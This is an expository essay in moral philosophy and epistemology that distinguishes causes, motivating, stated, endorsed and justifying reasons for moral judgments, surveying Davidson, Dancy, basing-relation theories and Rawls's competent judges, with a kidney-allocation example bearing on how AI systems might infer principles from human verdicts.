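# Causes and Justifications of Moral Judgments, and Which of Them AI Systems Should Infer

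## What "the reason for a judgment" can mean

A moral judgment is a judgment that something is right, wrong, permissible or required. Psychologists who study these judgments mostly ask which features of the case, or of the person judging, caused them. Moral philosophers mostly ask what would justify them. The word "reason" can mean a cause, a justification or a few other things, and some of the dispute over whether people know their own reasons depends on which meaning a writer has in mind. The distinction now also matters in practice to people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because some of those systems learn what people value partly from the judgments people make.

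Much of the discussion concerns verdicts, which are judgments on single cases. For example, a woman reads that a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, and she judges that patient A should get it. A principle is a general statement that yields verdicts on many cases, such as "give the organ to whoever will gain the most years of life from it". Someone who asks why the woman judged as she did may want to know what went on in her, what she saw in patient A's favour, or how she would defend her verdict. They may also be asking whether there is anything to be said for the verdict at all, which is a question more about the verdict than about her.

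### Othello

Philosophers have drawn the distinctions most carefully for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised by Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way in August 2024) separates normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of acting in a certain way, whether or not the person has thought of it. It is also called a "justifying reason" because it helps to justify the act. A motivating reason is a consideration that the person takes to favour the act and that she acts on. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why she acted, including things she never thought of.

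Their example is Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing, since she has been faithful and infidelity would hardly favour murder anyway. Her supposed infidelity still motivates Othello. He thinks about it beforehand and would cite it if someone asked him why he killed her. In the 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Alvarez explained the killing by his jealousy. Jealousy makes the act intelligible, but Othello does not think his own jealousy counts in favour of killing anyone.

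The 2024 text instead gives a less obvious explanatory reason, the fact that Othello believes Desdemona is unfaithful. This belief and the infidelity are different reasons. The belief is a fact about Othello, while the infidelity, had it occurred, would have been a fact about Desdemona, whose conduct he is deliberating about. Othello also really has the belief, whereas the infidelity never happened, and most philosophers hold that a falsehood cannot explain anything. Some also deny that a false consideration is a reason at all and call it an "apparent reason", while others say that Othello acted for a reason that was false. This disagreement makes little difference to telling the senses apart, since on either view only the infidelity seemed to Othello to count in favor of the killing.

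The same consideration can play several of these roles. Alvarez and Way imagine a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may both favour introducing it and be what moved her to do so. A corrupt Chancellor may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The policy has the same justification in both cases, but the reason for which it was adopted differs, and an observer who looked only at the policy could not tell the two Chancellors apart.

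A justifying reason can be outweighed and still be a reason. That a joke is funny favours telling it, even when the embarrassment it will cause someone is a stronger reason not to. Philosophers also disagree about how far ignorance affects which reasons a person has. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic, receives a glass of petrol with ice in it, and believes it is his drink. Objectivists hold that he has no justifying reason to drink it, whatever he believes, while perspectivists hold that he does, given how things reasonably look to him. The objectivist usage separates whether anything favoured an act from what the person thought favoured it, which is a fair argument for adopting that usage even if the perspectivists are right about rationality.

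### From actions to judgments

A verdict is more like a belief than like a killing or a tax, but Sylvan's survey article *Epistemic Reasons II* draws the same distinction for beliefs. Bobby thinks he will meet an old friend again, and his reason, though a terrible one, is that a fortune cookie said so. Jessie has a brain lesion that has caused some groundless beliefs to pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, but she has no reason of her own for them. Since "motivation" sounds odd for a belief, Sylvan borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's term "operative reason" for what Bobby has and Jessie lacks. An operative reason is the counterpart of a motivating reason, and the older term can safely be used for moral judgments. A motivating reason for a verdict is a consideration that the person took to favour it and in light of which she gave it.

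Epistemologists call the link between such a reason and the belief the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as holding between a reason and a belief if and only if the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. Philosophers dispute whether the relation has to be causal, as Donald Davidson argued for actions. The notion is useful because a person can have an excellent reason for a belief and still hold the belief on some other ground. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, compare such a person to someone who does the right thing for the wrong reasons, and add that bad grounds do not make a belief false. Similarly, a verdict can be correct even if the person reached it badly.

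Many philosophers treat acting and believing as instances of one phenomenon, or at least as species of one genus, but Blake-Turner notes that this assumption has recently met important challenges. The philosopher Constantine Sandis points out at least one real difference, which is that nobody holds a belief intentionally in the way that people perform actions intentionally. But the distinction between a mere cause and a person's own ground does not depend on the strong assumption, because the example of Jessie's lesion illustrates it for beliefs without relying on the example of Othello.

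*Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (Sandis, 2015) discusses how easily the reason for a person's choice is confused with the person's own reason for choosing. "The reason for her choosing product A was the colour of the packaging" can be true even if "her reason for choosing product A was the colour of the packaging" is false. Sandis shows that the inference from the first to the second is bad by applying it to a cow that died of BSE, a cattle disease. The reason for the cow's death was BSE, but it does not follow that the cow's reason for dying was BSE.

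Sandis also gives an example that is close to a moral verdict. Professor Moody believes that he grades essays purely on merit, but his grades shift with his mood. One day he finds a reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian, though in another mood he might have found it imaginative. Sandis thinks that Moody's motivating reason for the grade was still the supposed pedestrianism of the essay, and that it is a natural mistake to call his mood the "real reason". The mood is an explanatory reason. It influenced the grade through his motivating reason, since it explains why he believed what he did about the essay, why he took this to bear on the grade and how heavily he weighed it.

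Sandis uses such cases to draw the bolder conclusion that psychologists have produced no evidence that people are systematically wrong about the considerations they act on. One can accept the distinction but doubt this conclusion, because the cases show only that a hidden influence *can* work by changing what looks like a good reason, not that it usually does. Sandis himself allows for exceptions. Some people hold on to a moral condemnation after giving up every argument they had for it, and he says they have no grounds for their belief, "only causes".

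### What people say and what they would accept

Judgments bring in two more senses, because people are regularly asked to account for their judgments. A stated reason is what a person says when someone asks why she judged as she did. It may accurately report her motivating reason, or it may be a lie, a guess, a partial memory, or whatever sounds most respectable. How far a stated reason can differ from the motivating one depends partly on the theory of basing. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) lists rival accounts, including one that appeals to what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked for their reasons. On that kind of account, a candid answer is close to being right by definition, while on a causal account even a candid answer can be false.

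An endorsed reason is a consideration that the person would accept, after reflection, as supporting her judgment, whether or not she thought of it at the time. One well-known way to reflect is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting verdicts and principles to each other until they fit, but the definition does not require any particular procedure. The most similar idea in the literature on action is Williams's proposal, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has". Williams meant this as a condition on normative reasons, which is a much more ambitious claim than that people would endorse certain things on reflection.

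### The kidney respondent

In a more detailed version of the example of the woman with the two patients, patient A is 31, has two young children, and can expect about thirty more years of life from the transplant. Patient B is 58, has no dependents, and can expect about twelve. When the woman reads their ages, she thinks that a person of 31 has had too little of life, and she gives the kidney to A. A minute later, an interviewer asks her why, and she sincerely answers that A has dependent children. If she had an afternoon to think about how hospitals should share out organs, she would instead conclude that the kidney should go where it adds the most years of life, and that this is why A should get it.

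Youth is her motivating reason, dependents are her stated reason, and years of life gained is her endorsed reason. Youth is also an explanatory reason, since it explains the verdict, and there are no doubt others behind it that she doesn't know about (perhaps her own age, or a cousin who died young). Her mistake in the interview may be an ordinary one. She had also noticed the children, and a person can be aware of two considerations in favour of something while acting on only one.

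Suppose instead that the respondent never saw A's youth as a point in A's favour, but that it made her more sympathetic to A, so she gave the two children more weight than she would have for an older parent. She is then in Professor Moody's position. The children are her motivating reason, A's youth is merely explanatory, and what she told the interviewer is true. Yet in both versions of the story, she might well have chosen differently if A had been 58. A researcher who varied A's age and saw her verdict change would learn that age affects her verdicts, but would not yet know whether she had misreported her reason.

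We need a theory of justifying reasons to tell whether youth, dependents or years of life gained *justifies* her verdict. Facts about what she thought, said or would accept don't settle this on their own. On views that tie justifying reasons to valuable ends, years of life are a promising candidate, and youth may count only as a rough sign of them. Dependents are harder to place. Children's interest in keeping a parent surely matters, but many people would balk at ranking patients by family size. On a view like Williams's, the reason she endorses is a stronger candidate, because she would arrive at it by deliberating soundly from motivations she already has. Some Kantians think that sound deliberation would lead everyone to the same answer, whatever motivations they started with. If they are right, her conclusion may owe too much to the motivations she happened to have. Even someone who accepts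 Williams's view has to allow for factual mistakes. If the doctors had confused the two patients' files and A stood to gain only five years, the consideration she endorses would be false. It would then not favour giving A the kidney, just as Desdemona's supposed infidelity did not favour killing her.

### Inferring principles from verdicts

The term "a person's principle" is ambiguous in the same way. *Elements of Moral Cognition*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of John Mikhail's book on the philosopher John Rawls's comparison between morality and grammar, describes a distinction that Rawls took from linguistics. Operative principles are the ones that actually produce people's judgments. Express principles are the ones people state, and they can't simply be assumed to explain those judgments. In the first version of the kidney respondent's story, her operative principle would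 be "whoever is younger" and her express principle would be "whoever has dependents." Neither is the principle she would accept after her free afternoon.

An AI system infers principles from a person's verdicts when it looks for general statements that would yield those verdicts and uses them to predict or decide cases she has not judged. Designers may want this for value alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. The system cannot tell from the verdict for A alone whether the principle is youth, dependents or years gained, since each favours A. It needs cases in which these considerations favour different patients. Suppose C is 25, childless, and likely to gain eight years because of another illness, while D is 45, with three children and twenty years to gain. Youth favours C, while dependents and years gained favour D. Suppose also that E is 35 and childless,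 with twenty-five years to gain, while F is 50, with two children and twelve years to gain. Youth and years gained favour E, while dependents favour F. If the respondent keeps judging quickly, as she did before, she will probably choose C and E, and the system will conclude that youth is her principle. That may satisfy a designer who instructs it to find "her actual reasons", because youth is what moved her. But the phrase could also mean the reason she sincerely gave, dependents, which would have sent the kidneys to D and F, or the reason she would stand by after thinking it over, years gained, which would have sent them to D and E.

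## Whether the reason for which someone judges must be a cause

The kidney respondent saw two points in patient A's favour, A's youth and A's children, and she gave A the kidney because of A's youth. If "because" means that the thought of A's youth caused her verdict, she can be wrong about her reason, just as people can be wrong about what gave them a headache. If "because" isn't causal, her sincere answer to the interviewer may deserve more authority than a guess about causes would. Philosophers have debated this mostly about actions, and a partly separate literature covers beliefs.

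### Having a reason and acting on it

In the early 1960s many philosophers were sure that a reason could not be a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, gives the example of Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. These philosophers held that even this explanation did not cite his decision as a cause of his kneeling. Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted almost unchanged in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), did more than any other article to change this view.

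Davidson first argues that a reason explains an action only if it shows us something the agent saw, or thought he saw, in the action. So anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" toward actions of some kind, and believes that his own action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, aesthetic principles and passing urges. They need not involve believing that the action is worth doing, since a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it a good idea. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the *primary reason* for the action.

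The official definition also refers to descriptions. R is a primary reason why someone performed an action A "under the description d" only if R consists of a pro attitude toward actions with a certain property and a belief that A, under that description, has the property. Descriptions matter because one action can have many. If a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler, he has done one thing that we can describe in four ways. Wanting to turn on the light was his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler. Similarly, if the respondent chose patient A, who happens to live nearer the hospital than patient B, she chose the nearer patient, but she had no reason for choosing the nearer patient as such.

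The argument that reasons are causes starts from the fact that someone may have a reason to do a thing, and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson later gives the example of a man who poisons Charles. The man wants to save Charles pain, and he also wants Charles out of the way. Each want, with the belief that poison will satisfy it, makes the act reasonable from his point of view, so both reasons fit the action. But perhaps only one of them made him do it. Something more than fit must distinguish that reason, and it is what we mean when we say that he acted *because* he had it. Causation, a relation we already understand from other cases, would supply the difference.

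Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that this argument relies on the lack of a rival account. Davidson more or less admits this when he defends the causal scheme as the best one "failing a satisfactory alternative". An opponent therefore needs only a decent alternative. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* offers a possible one, arguing that to explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another, a causalist has to add that the first was motivationally stronger, and that people who reject causalism can appeal to strength too.

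The first half of this seems right, since "it caused the action" doesn't tell us why the person acted on that reason rather than another. But we also want to know what acting on a reason consists in, and strength alone doesn't settle that, because a strong reason can play no part in what someone does. In a later essay, Davidson notes that a person may want something, believe that a certain act is the best way to get it, and fail to put the two together. If "stronger" means "more apt to move the person", it is hard to read the word as anything but causal.

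### Anscombe's question and Melden's driver

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) was one of the books Davidson was writing against. She held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in a certain sense. A man who knocks over a cup because a face at the window made him jump can tell us what caused the accident, but he has no reason to offer, and the question does not apply in her sense. It also does not apply if he didn't know he was knocking over the cup. A man working a pump, by contrast, may answer that he is filling the cistern. This tells us more about what he is doing, and he knows it without observing himself.

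Verdicts are similar. When the interviewer asks the kidney respondent why she chose A, "I was tired" or "A's file was on top" would answer a different question. She also doesn't look for evidence about herself before she replies. But Anscombe's question identifies only the sort of answer we want, not what makes "because A is young" true and "because A has children" false when she had both thoughts.

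A. I. Melden argued more directly that reasons cannot be causes. His example is a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. When we cite the driver's intention, we explain the movement by identifying it as signalling. But Melden thought a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and here the driver's reason is that he wants to signal, and signalling is what he does. On this view, the reason and the action are too closely connected in meaning to be cause and effect.

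Davidson replies that people often redescribe an event in terms of its cause. When we call an injury a burn, we say something about what caused it, but nobody concludes that the burn and the fire are one event. He also argues that how we describe two events affects whether the descriptions are logically connected, but not whether one event caused the other. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B" and truly say "the cause of B caused B". That sentence is true by logic alone, but A still caused B.

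He also considers what would follow if wanting to turn on the light simply *meant* being ready to do whatever one believed would turn it on. The want would then entail the action, much as "it is water-soluble and someone put it in water" entails "it dissolved". It would still have some explanatory value, as solubility does. In fact the connection is looser, because desires also show themselves in feelings and in actions that they give no reason for. A full description of the driver's situation, including that he is approaching a turn and knows he ought to signal, shows that he had a reason to raise his arm, but he might have raised it to wave to a friend. Melden's argument fails as he stated it, and his example still leaves a gap between having a reason and acting for it, which causation was supposed to fill.

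Two other objections matter more for moral judgments. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that ordinary causal claims imply generalisations, whereas "he did it because she threatened him" does not imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances. Davidson answers that a causal claim requires *some* law to cover the case, but the law may use different terms from the claim. For example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but nobody would look for a law linking events reported on those pages. The laws behind human action may be neurological. So the thought of A's youth could have caused this verdict even if youth has no regular effect on the respondent's verdicts. Finding a principle in those verdicts therefore requires more than the cause of a single one.

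The last objection is that people seem to know their own reasons without observation or induction, which is not how we know ordinary causes. Davidson grants that a person usually neither has nor needs evidence about her own reasons, but he denies that this makes her infallible. He thinks she is especially likely to be wrong when she has two reasons and only one of them pleases her, as with the poisoner who would rather think of himself as merciful. He adds that we can sometimes recognise a causal connection without inductive evidence. Speaks complains, fairly, that this does nothing to make such knowledge intelligible. Davidson's reply shows at most that the causal view is compatible with our usual confidence about our reasons. Experiments are needed to find out how often that confidence is misplaced.

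### Dancy's normative constraint

Davidson held that the reasons for which people act are mental states, a belief and a pro attitude. Philosophers call this view psychologism. Jonathan Dancy objects to it with his "normative constraint", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on reasons for action. The constraint is that a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could be among the reasons in favour of acting. Those reasons are mostly facts about the world. For example, the reason to run out of a burning building is the fire, not the belief that there is one. If motivating reasons are beliefs and the things that favour actions are not, then nobody can act for a good reason.

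The constraint has some appeal in the kidney case. The fact that A is 31 may favour giving A the kidney, but the respondent's belief that A is 31 doesn't, and she wasn't thinking about her beliefs anyway. Sometimes, though, a belief is itself a reason. If a climber's belief that a cliff is crumbling would make her nervous enough to fall, that belief is a reason for her to stay off it.

Michael Smith, who defends psychologism, starts from how people talk. We say "Angus punched his boss because he had been fired" and mention Angus's belief only if we doubt that he was fired. According to Smith, this is because mentioning the belief would suggest doubt. The belief could explain the punch whether or not we mention it. The case where Angus is mistaken is harder for Dancy, since Angus can't have punched his boss because he had been fired if he hadn't been. James Lenman's 2009 entry in the Stanford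 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dancy's answer, which is that we can say "his reason for doing it was that it would increase his pension" and add that he was quite wrong about the pension. Dancy accepts that an explanation which can cite a falsehood in this way is not causal. Anyone who thinks Davidson was right about the poisoner will find that hard to accept.

Defenders of psychologism can also reply to the constraint more directly, by denying that the motivating reason and the good reason must be the same thing when someone acts for a good reason. Susanne Mantel has defended this reply, and Lenman thinks it the most promising. If a man's belief that the building is on fire moves him to leave, and the fire is a good reason to leave, he acts for that reason because his belief *represents* it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that if the good reason is what the man believes,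 it is not a mental state, and if the reason is his state of believing, it is unclear whether the reply addresses Dancy's objection at all.

That may be so, but little of this bears on whether causation is necessary. Dancy denies that our reasons are themselves the causes, but as *Epistemic Reasons II* notes, he doesn't deny that the mental states that represent them are causally active. So we can say that the respondent's reason was the consideration that A is young, and that it was her reason only if her taking it to favour A helped cause the verdict. This satisfies Dancy's constraint and keeps what was persuasive in the example of the poisoner.

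### The climber who lets go

Being a cause is still not enough to make something the reason for which a person acts. In a 1973 essay, Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This want and belief so unnerve him that they cause his grip to loosen. They could have explained his letting go on purpose, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

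Some deviant chains go wrong outside the person. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the effect must come about roughly as set out in the agent's practical reasoning, which excludes this case. It doesn't exclude the case of the climber, where the chain goes wrong inside the person. We could require that the climber's want and belief first cause a further want to loosen his hold, but then we would have to ask how they caused that want and how it caused the movement. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

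Speaks asks whether this leaves the causalist's "because" as unexplained as the opponents'. To some extent it does, since much of what causation was meant to explain now depends on the phrase "in the right way". But the 1963 article gave only necessary conditions, and the climber is not a counterexample to those. We can also tell, without knowing exactly which causal routes count, that the poisoner's idle motive was not the reason for which he acted.

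Verdicts can go wrong like this too. Suppose the respondent reads about A's two children and thinks that they count in favour of choosing A. They also remind her that she is late to collect her own children, and she is so flustered that she chooses whichever patient comes first in the file, who is A. Reading about A's children caused her verdict, but they were not the reason for which she chose A. Her verdict might well change if the children were removed from the file, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that they had been her reason.

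### Reasons for believing

For beliefs, the corresponding question is what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason, a connection epistemologists call the basing relation. According to Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, they care about the answer because a belief is only justifiable, not justified, when the person has good reasons for it but does not base it on them.

Most theories say that the connection is causal, and they run into the climber's problem at once. Alvin Plantinga's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on basing, is a man who suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia is part of what causes him to believe that his leg hurts, but it is obviously not his evidence for it. There are several proposed repairs:

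- Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. The sight of Sylvia works through the spill and the pain, so it drops out. However, if Sally infers one thing from her evidence and then a second thing from the first, McCain has to say that her last belief merely depends on the original evidence and is not based on it.
- John Turri requires that the reason's causing the belief manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. *Epistemic Reasons II* objects that the trait could be a bad habit that links a belief to something the person herself thinks irrelevant, and it is hard to call that her reason.
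- Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief *because* the person believes that it supports the belief. The man with the scalded leg has no such belief about Sylvia.

Ye's version is closest to the idea of a motivating reason. Critics say that similar requirements are too strong, since someone can believe for a reason without having the concept of a reason. Requiring only that the person *treat* the consideration as a reason avoids that objection.

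Causal theorists also disagree about timing. Some hold that the reason for a belief is what first produced it, which explains how people can have a reason for believing that tigers are native to Asia long after forgetting where they learned it. Others hold that the reason is what sustains the belief now. The second view allows a person's reason to change while her verdict stays the same. The kidney respondent might first choose A because A is young, and later, after some thought, keep that verdict only because of the years of life A would gain.

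### Lehrer's lawyer

The best-known case against all causal theories is Keith Lehrer's. A lawyer is defending a man accused of eight horrible murders. The evidence points to his client for the first seven, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and comes to believe from a reading that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then goes over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows he is right. He sees that the reasoning is good, but only the cards sustain his belief. The crimes are so grisly that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found, and without the cards this wish would have kept him doubting.

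Lehrer thought that the reasoning nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If he is right, and if knowledge requires a belief based on a good reason, then the lawyer's belief is based on reasoning that does not cause it. A causal theorist will deny that the lawyer knows. Alvin Goldman found the example unconvincing for this reason, and Turri called it clearly false that the belief is based on the evidence. *Epistemic Reasons II* points out that the evidence must make no difference at all to whether the lawyer believes in his client's innocence, because if it were even a partial cause, a causal theory could count the belief as based on it. If the lawyer is that unresponsive to the evidence, it is much less clear that he knows.

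Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the lawyer's case with a counterfactual account. On his view, a belief can be based on a reason that did not cause it. Roughly, the reason must be one that would have caused the belief if the actual cause had been absent and the person had still held both the belief and the reason. If the lawyer had not relied on the cards but had still come to believe in his client's innocence, his wish to see the crimes solved could not have prevented the belief, and the reasoning would have caused it. Swain calls such a reason a pseudo-overdeterminant. In genuine overdetermination, by contrast, two causes both operate and either would have been enough.

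This gets the result Lehrer wanted, but it also counts some reasons that had no effect. Suppose the poisoner killed Charles purely to be rid of him. Without that motive, mercy might well have led him to the same act. If we extended Swain's test from beliefs to actions, it would wrongly count mercy, the motive he would like to think he had, as a reason for which he killed Charles.

The doxastic account, which Joseph Tolliver and Lehrer adopted, drops the causal requirement. On this account, to base a belief on a reason is to have a further belief that the reason is a good one for holding the first. The lawyer has this further belief about the evidence, so his belief is based on the evidence (and on the cards as well, if he thinks them a good reason). But this removes the distinction that started the dispute. If the poisoner thinks that both of his motives favour the poisoning, a doxastic account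 of action implies that he acts on both. And if someone thinks up a justification an hour after her verdict and sincerely accepts it, the account makes it her reason from that moment.

A defender could reply that, unlike a poisoning, a belief is something a person continues to hold, and that what matters is which reasons she now thinks support it. It is sensible to care about those reasons, but they are closer to endorsed reasons than to motivating ones, and they don't explain why the lawyer came to believe what he does. Hybrid theories, such as Robert Audi's, require both that the reason cause the belief and that the person believe it to be a good reason. They exclude the lawyer's evidence, along with other reasons that do not cause the belief, and they conflict more with Lehrer's intuition than with ordinary ways of talking about why people believe things.

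### Settling a question

Pamela Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, thinks that Davidson's way of answering his opening question has caused confusion, and offers what she calls a minimal and formal account. On her view, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. A person acts for a reason when she takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether to do something, thereby comes to intend it, and carries out the intention. Likewise, she believes something for a reason when she takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether it is so.

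For the respondent, the question is whether A should get the kidney. A's youth and the fact that A has children both bear on it. The interviewer will think better of her if she picks the parent, but that bears on a different question, whether to *say* "A", so it could not be her reason for the judgment itself. The account also handles the deviant cases rather well. The climber never settled whether to let go, and the flustered respondent did not treat the fact that A has children as settling who should get the kidney.

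It is less clear that Hieronymi's account lets us do without causes. The respondent had noticed both the youth and the children, and something must make it true that she took the youth, not the children, to settle the matter. If this is a fact about which thought led her to her conclusion, the account still depends on causation. If it is just whatever she would sincerely say, she could not be sincerely wrong about it, yet the poisoner's self-flattery suggests that people can be. The account is more convincing as a description of what a reason has to cause, namely the settling of a question, than as a substitute for the causal condition.

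In the first version of the respondent's story, A's youth moved her to her verdict, but she sincerely cited A's children as her reason. The accounts disagree about this case. In the table, her verdict counts as an action or a belief, depending on which the account requires. The table also includes two other accounts of basing that Bondy lists.

| Account | Her reason for choosing A | Her answer, "A has children" |
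|---|---|---|
| Davidson: the reason is a cause | Her belief that A is young, with her pro attitude toward helping the young | Mistaken |
| Dancy: the reason is a consideration, and explains without being a cause | A's youth | Mistaken, but not about a cause |
| Sustaining cause | Whatever keeps the verdict in place, which is A's youth at first | Mistaken, unless the children had come to sustain the verdict by the time she spoke |
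| Swain: counterfactual | A's youth, and also the children if they would have produced the verdict without it | True but incomplete if they would have; otherwise mistaken |
| Doxastic | Anything she believes to be a good reason for the verdict, including the children | True, though perhaps incomplete |
| Causal and doxastic combined | A's youth, if she also believes it to be a good reason | Mistaken |
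| Dispositional: she would revise or drop the verdict if she lost the reason | Depends on what she would do if she learned that A was older, or childless | True only if learning that A was childless would shake her verdict |
| What she would say in defence of the verdict | A's children | True |
| Hieronymi: the reason is what she took to settle the question | A's youth, if that is what she took to settle it | Mistaken, on the same condition |

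## How a principle can justify a judgment it did not produce

Suppose we knew that the kidney respondent chose A because A was young, and that the years of life A would gain had nothing to do with it. We still wouldn't know whether A should get the kidney. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a causal theory of basing can explain how someone took a reason into account, whether or not that reason helps to justify her belief. So the years of life A would gain might justify the respondent's verdict even though they didn't influence it.

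### Having a justification and using it

Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes two jurors at the trial of a Mr. Mansour who have both closely followed good evidence of his guilt. Miss Knowit bases her belief that he is guilty on the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Epistemologists say that both jurors have *propositional justification*, because each has good reason to believe that Mansour is guilty. Only Miss Knowit has *doxastic justification*, because only she believes it for that reason. Melis (2018), in *The Intertwinement of Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes a common view that propositional justification comes first, and that doxastic justification also requires basing the belief on the reasons that justify it.

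The distinction also applies to moral verdicts if we treat them as beliefs about what should happen. The respondent knew from the file that A would gain many more years than B. If that is a good reason to choose A, she had propositional justification for her verdict as soon as she had read the file. But if she chose A only because 31 struck her as young, and youth is not a good reason, her verdict lacked doxastic justification, as Miss Not's belief did. She could gain that justification without changing her verdict, by coming to hold it because of the extra years A would gain.

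Turri thinks that the common view leaves out how people use their reasons. Two more jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, both know that Mansour had a motive and had threatened the victim, that several witnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Both infer that he is guilty. But Miss Improper thinks that these facts make his guilt likely because the tea leaves say so. She bases her belief on excellent evidence, and takes it to be evidence, yet her belief isn't justified. One could object that the tea leaves are an extra, bad basis for it. To meet this objection, Turri adds Mr. Lacy, who knows that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. He concludes from these two premises alone that the Spurs will win, but he does so by following the rule that any two premises entail any conclusion, so his belief isn't justified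 either.

Turri proposes to reverse the order of explanation. A proposition is justified for someone because she has at least one way of coming to believe it that would make her belief justified. Whether the respondent already had a justification when the interviewer spoke to her would then depend partly on what she could do with a free afternoon. A small child who did not know what life expectancy is might look at the same file and lack that justification, although the thirty years would favour giving A the kidney just as much. "The principle justifies her verdict" can therefore mean that there really is a reason to choose A, or that she is in a position to choose A for that reason.

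Silva's *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* challenges the view that a justified belief must have the right basis. If he is right, the respondent's verdict might be justified in both senses even though it rests on A's youth. But we would then need another explanation of what is wrong with Miss Not.

### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests, and described one that does not depend on what caused anyone's judgments. He thought the objectivity of moral knowledge depended on whether such a procedure exists, not on whether emotions cause moral judgments.

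The procedure starts by picking out competent judges, who have at least normal intelligence and know the ordinary facts of life and the particular facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, reconsider their opinions and try to allow for their own prejudices. They can imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were their own. Rawls deliberately leaves a judge's moral principles out of the definition. He wants to argue for certain principles on the grounds that competent judges "seem to apply them intuitively", and this argument would be circular if judges counted as competent because they applied those principles.

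Rawls then selects their *considered* judgments. For a judgment to count as considered, the judge must be safe from the consequences of her decision and must not stand to gain by it. The conflict must be real, and she must have inquired carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a chance to speak. She must feel certain. Competent judges at other times and places must generally have decided similar cases the same way. Finally, the judgment must be "intuitive with respect to ethical principles", which means that the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying such principles. It may still follow a long inquiry and even the use of a common-sense rule, such as that people ought to keep promises. This last condition matters because we can't honestly test a principle against judgments that people made by applying it. If the respondent had been a hospital official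 following a policy of maximising years of life, her choice of A would have been no evidence for the policy.

The respondent's actual verdict does not meet these demanding conditions, because her case is invented and nobody heard from either patient. Verdicts in most experiments on moral judgment would fail to meet them for the same reason.

Rawls calls the next step *explication*. An explication of a set of considered judgments is a set of principles such that, if any competent person applied them intelligently and consistently to the same cases, her judgments would match the considered ones case by case. Rawls says that an explication is "not a theory about the actual causes" of the judgments. It doesn't matter to him whether judges intuit special moral properties or have emotional attitudes with psychological and social causes. His only causal claim is that the principles *could* produce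 the judgments in someone who consciously adopted them.

Rawls requires that the competent judges did not use the principles consciously and systematically. He does not say that they used them unconsciously, though some of his phrases suggest it. He calls the principles "implicit in" the judgments, and when he compares ethics with inductive logic he hopes to find principles of weighing evidence that are "actually used". It is hard to know how much weight to give these phrases. His definition of explication doesn't require unconscious use, and in his most careful passage he sets the question aside.

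Several explications can therefore be equally good. For example, a principle of youth and a principle of years gained both yield the choice of A over B. According to Rawls, showing that an explication is unsatisfactory requires finding considered judgments for which it yields no answer or the wrong one. A confident choice of an older patient who would gain more years would count against the principle of youth. If two sets of principles matched every considered judgment, Rawls would prefer the simpler set, regardless of what the judges had been thinking.

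Matching considered judgments is only Rawls's first ground for accepting a principle. He also wants competent judges to come to accept it after free discussion, and wants it to settle cases that had perplexed them, such as the problem of punishment. Lastly, when the principle conflicts with some of their considered judgments, they should be willing to keep the principle and reject those judgments. For example, people often blame others for traits they could not have chosen to be without. When someone points out that this conflicts with the rule against condemning people for such traits, they frequently keep the rule and withdraw the blame. Rawls adds that it is desirable, though not essential, to find that a factual mistake or a narrow bias lay behind the rejected judgment. Here the cause of a judgment does matter, because it can be a reason to distrust the judgment, which is the idea behind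 debunking arguments.

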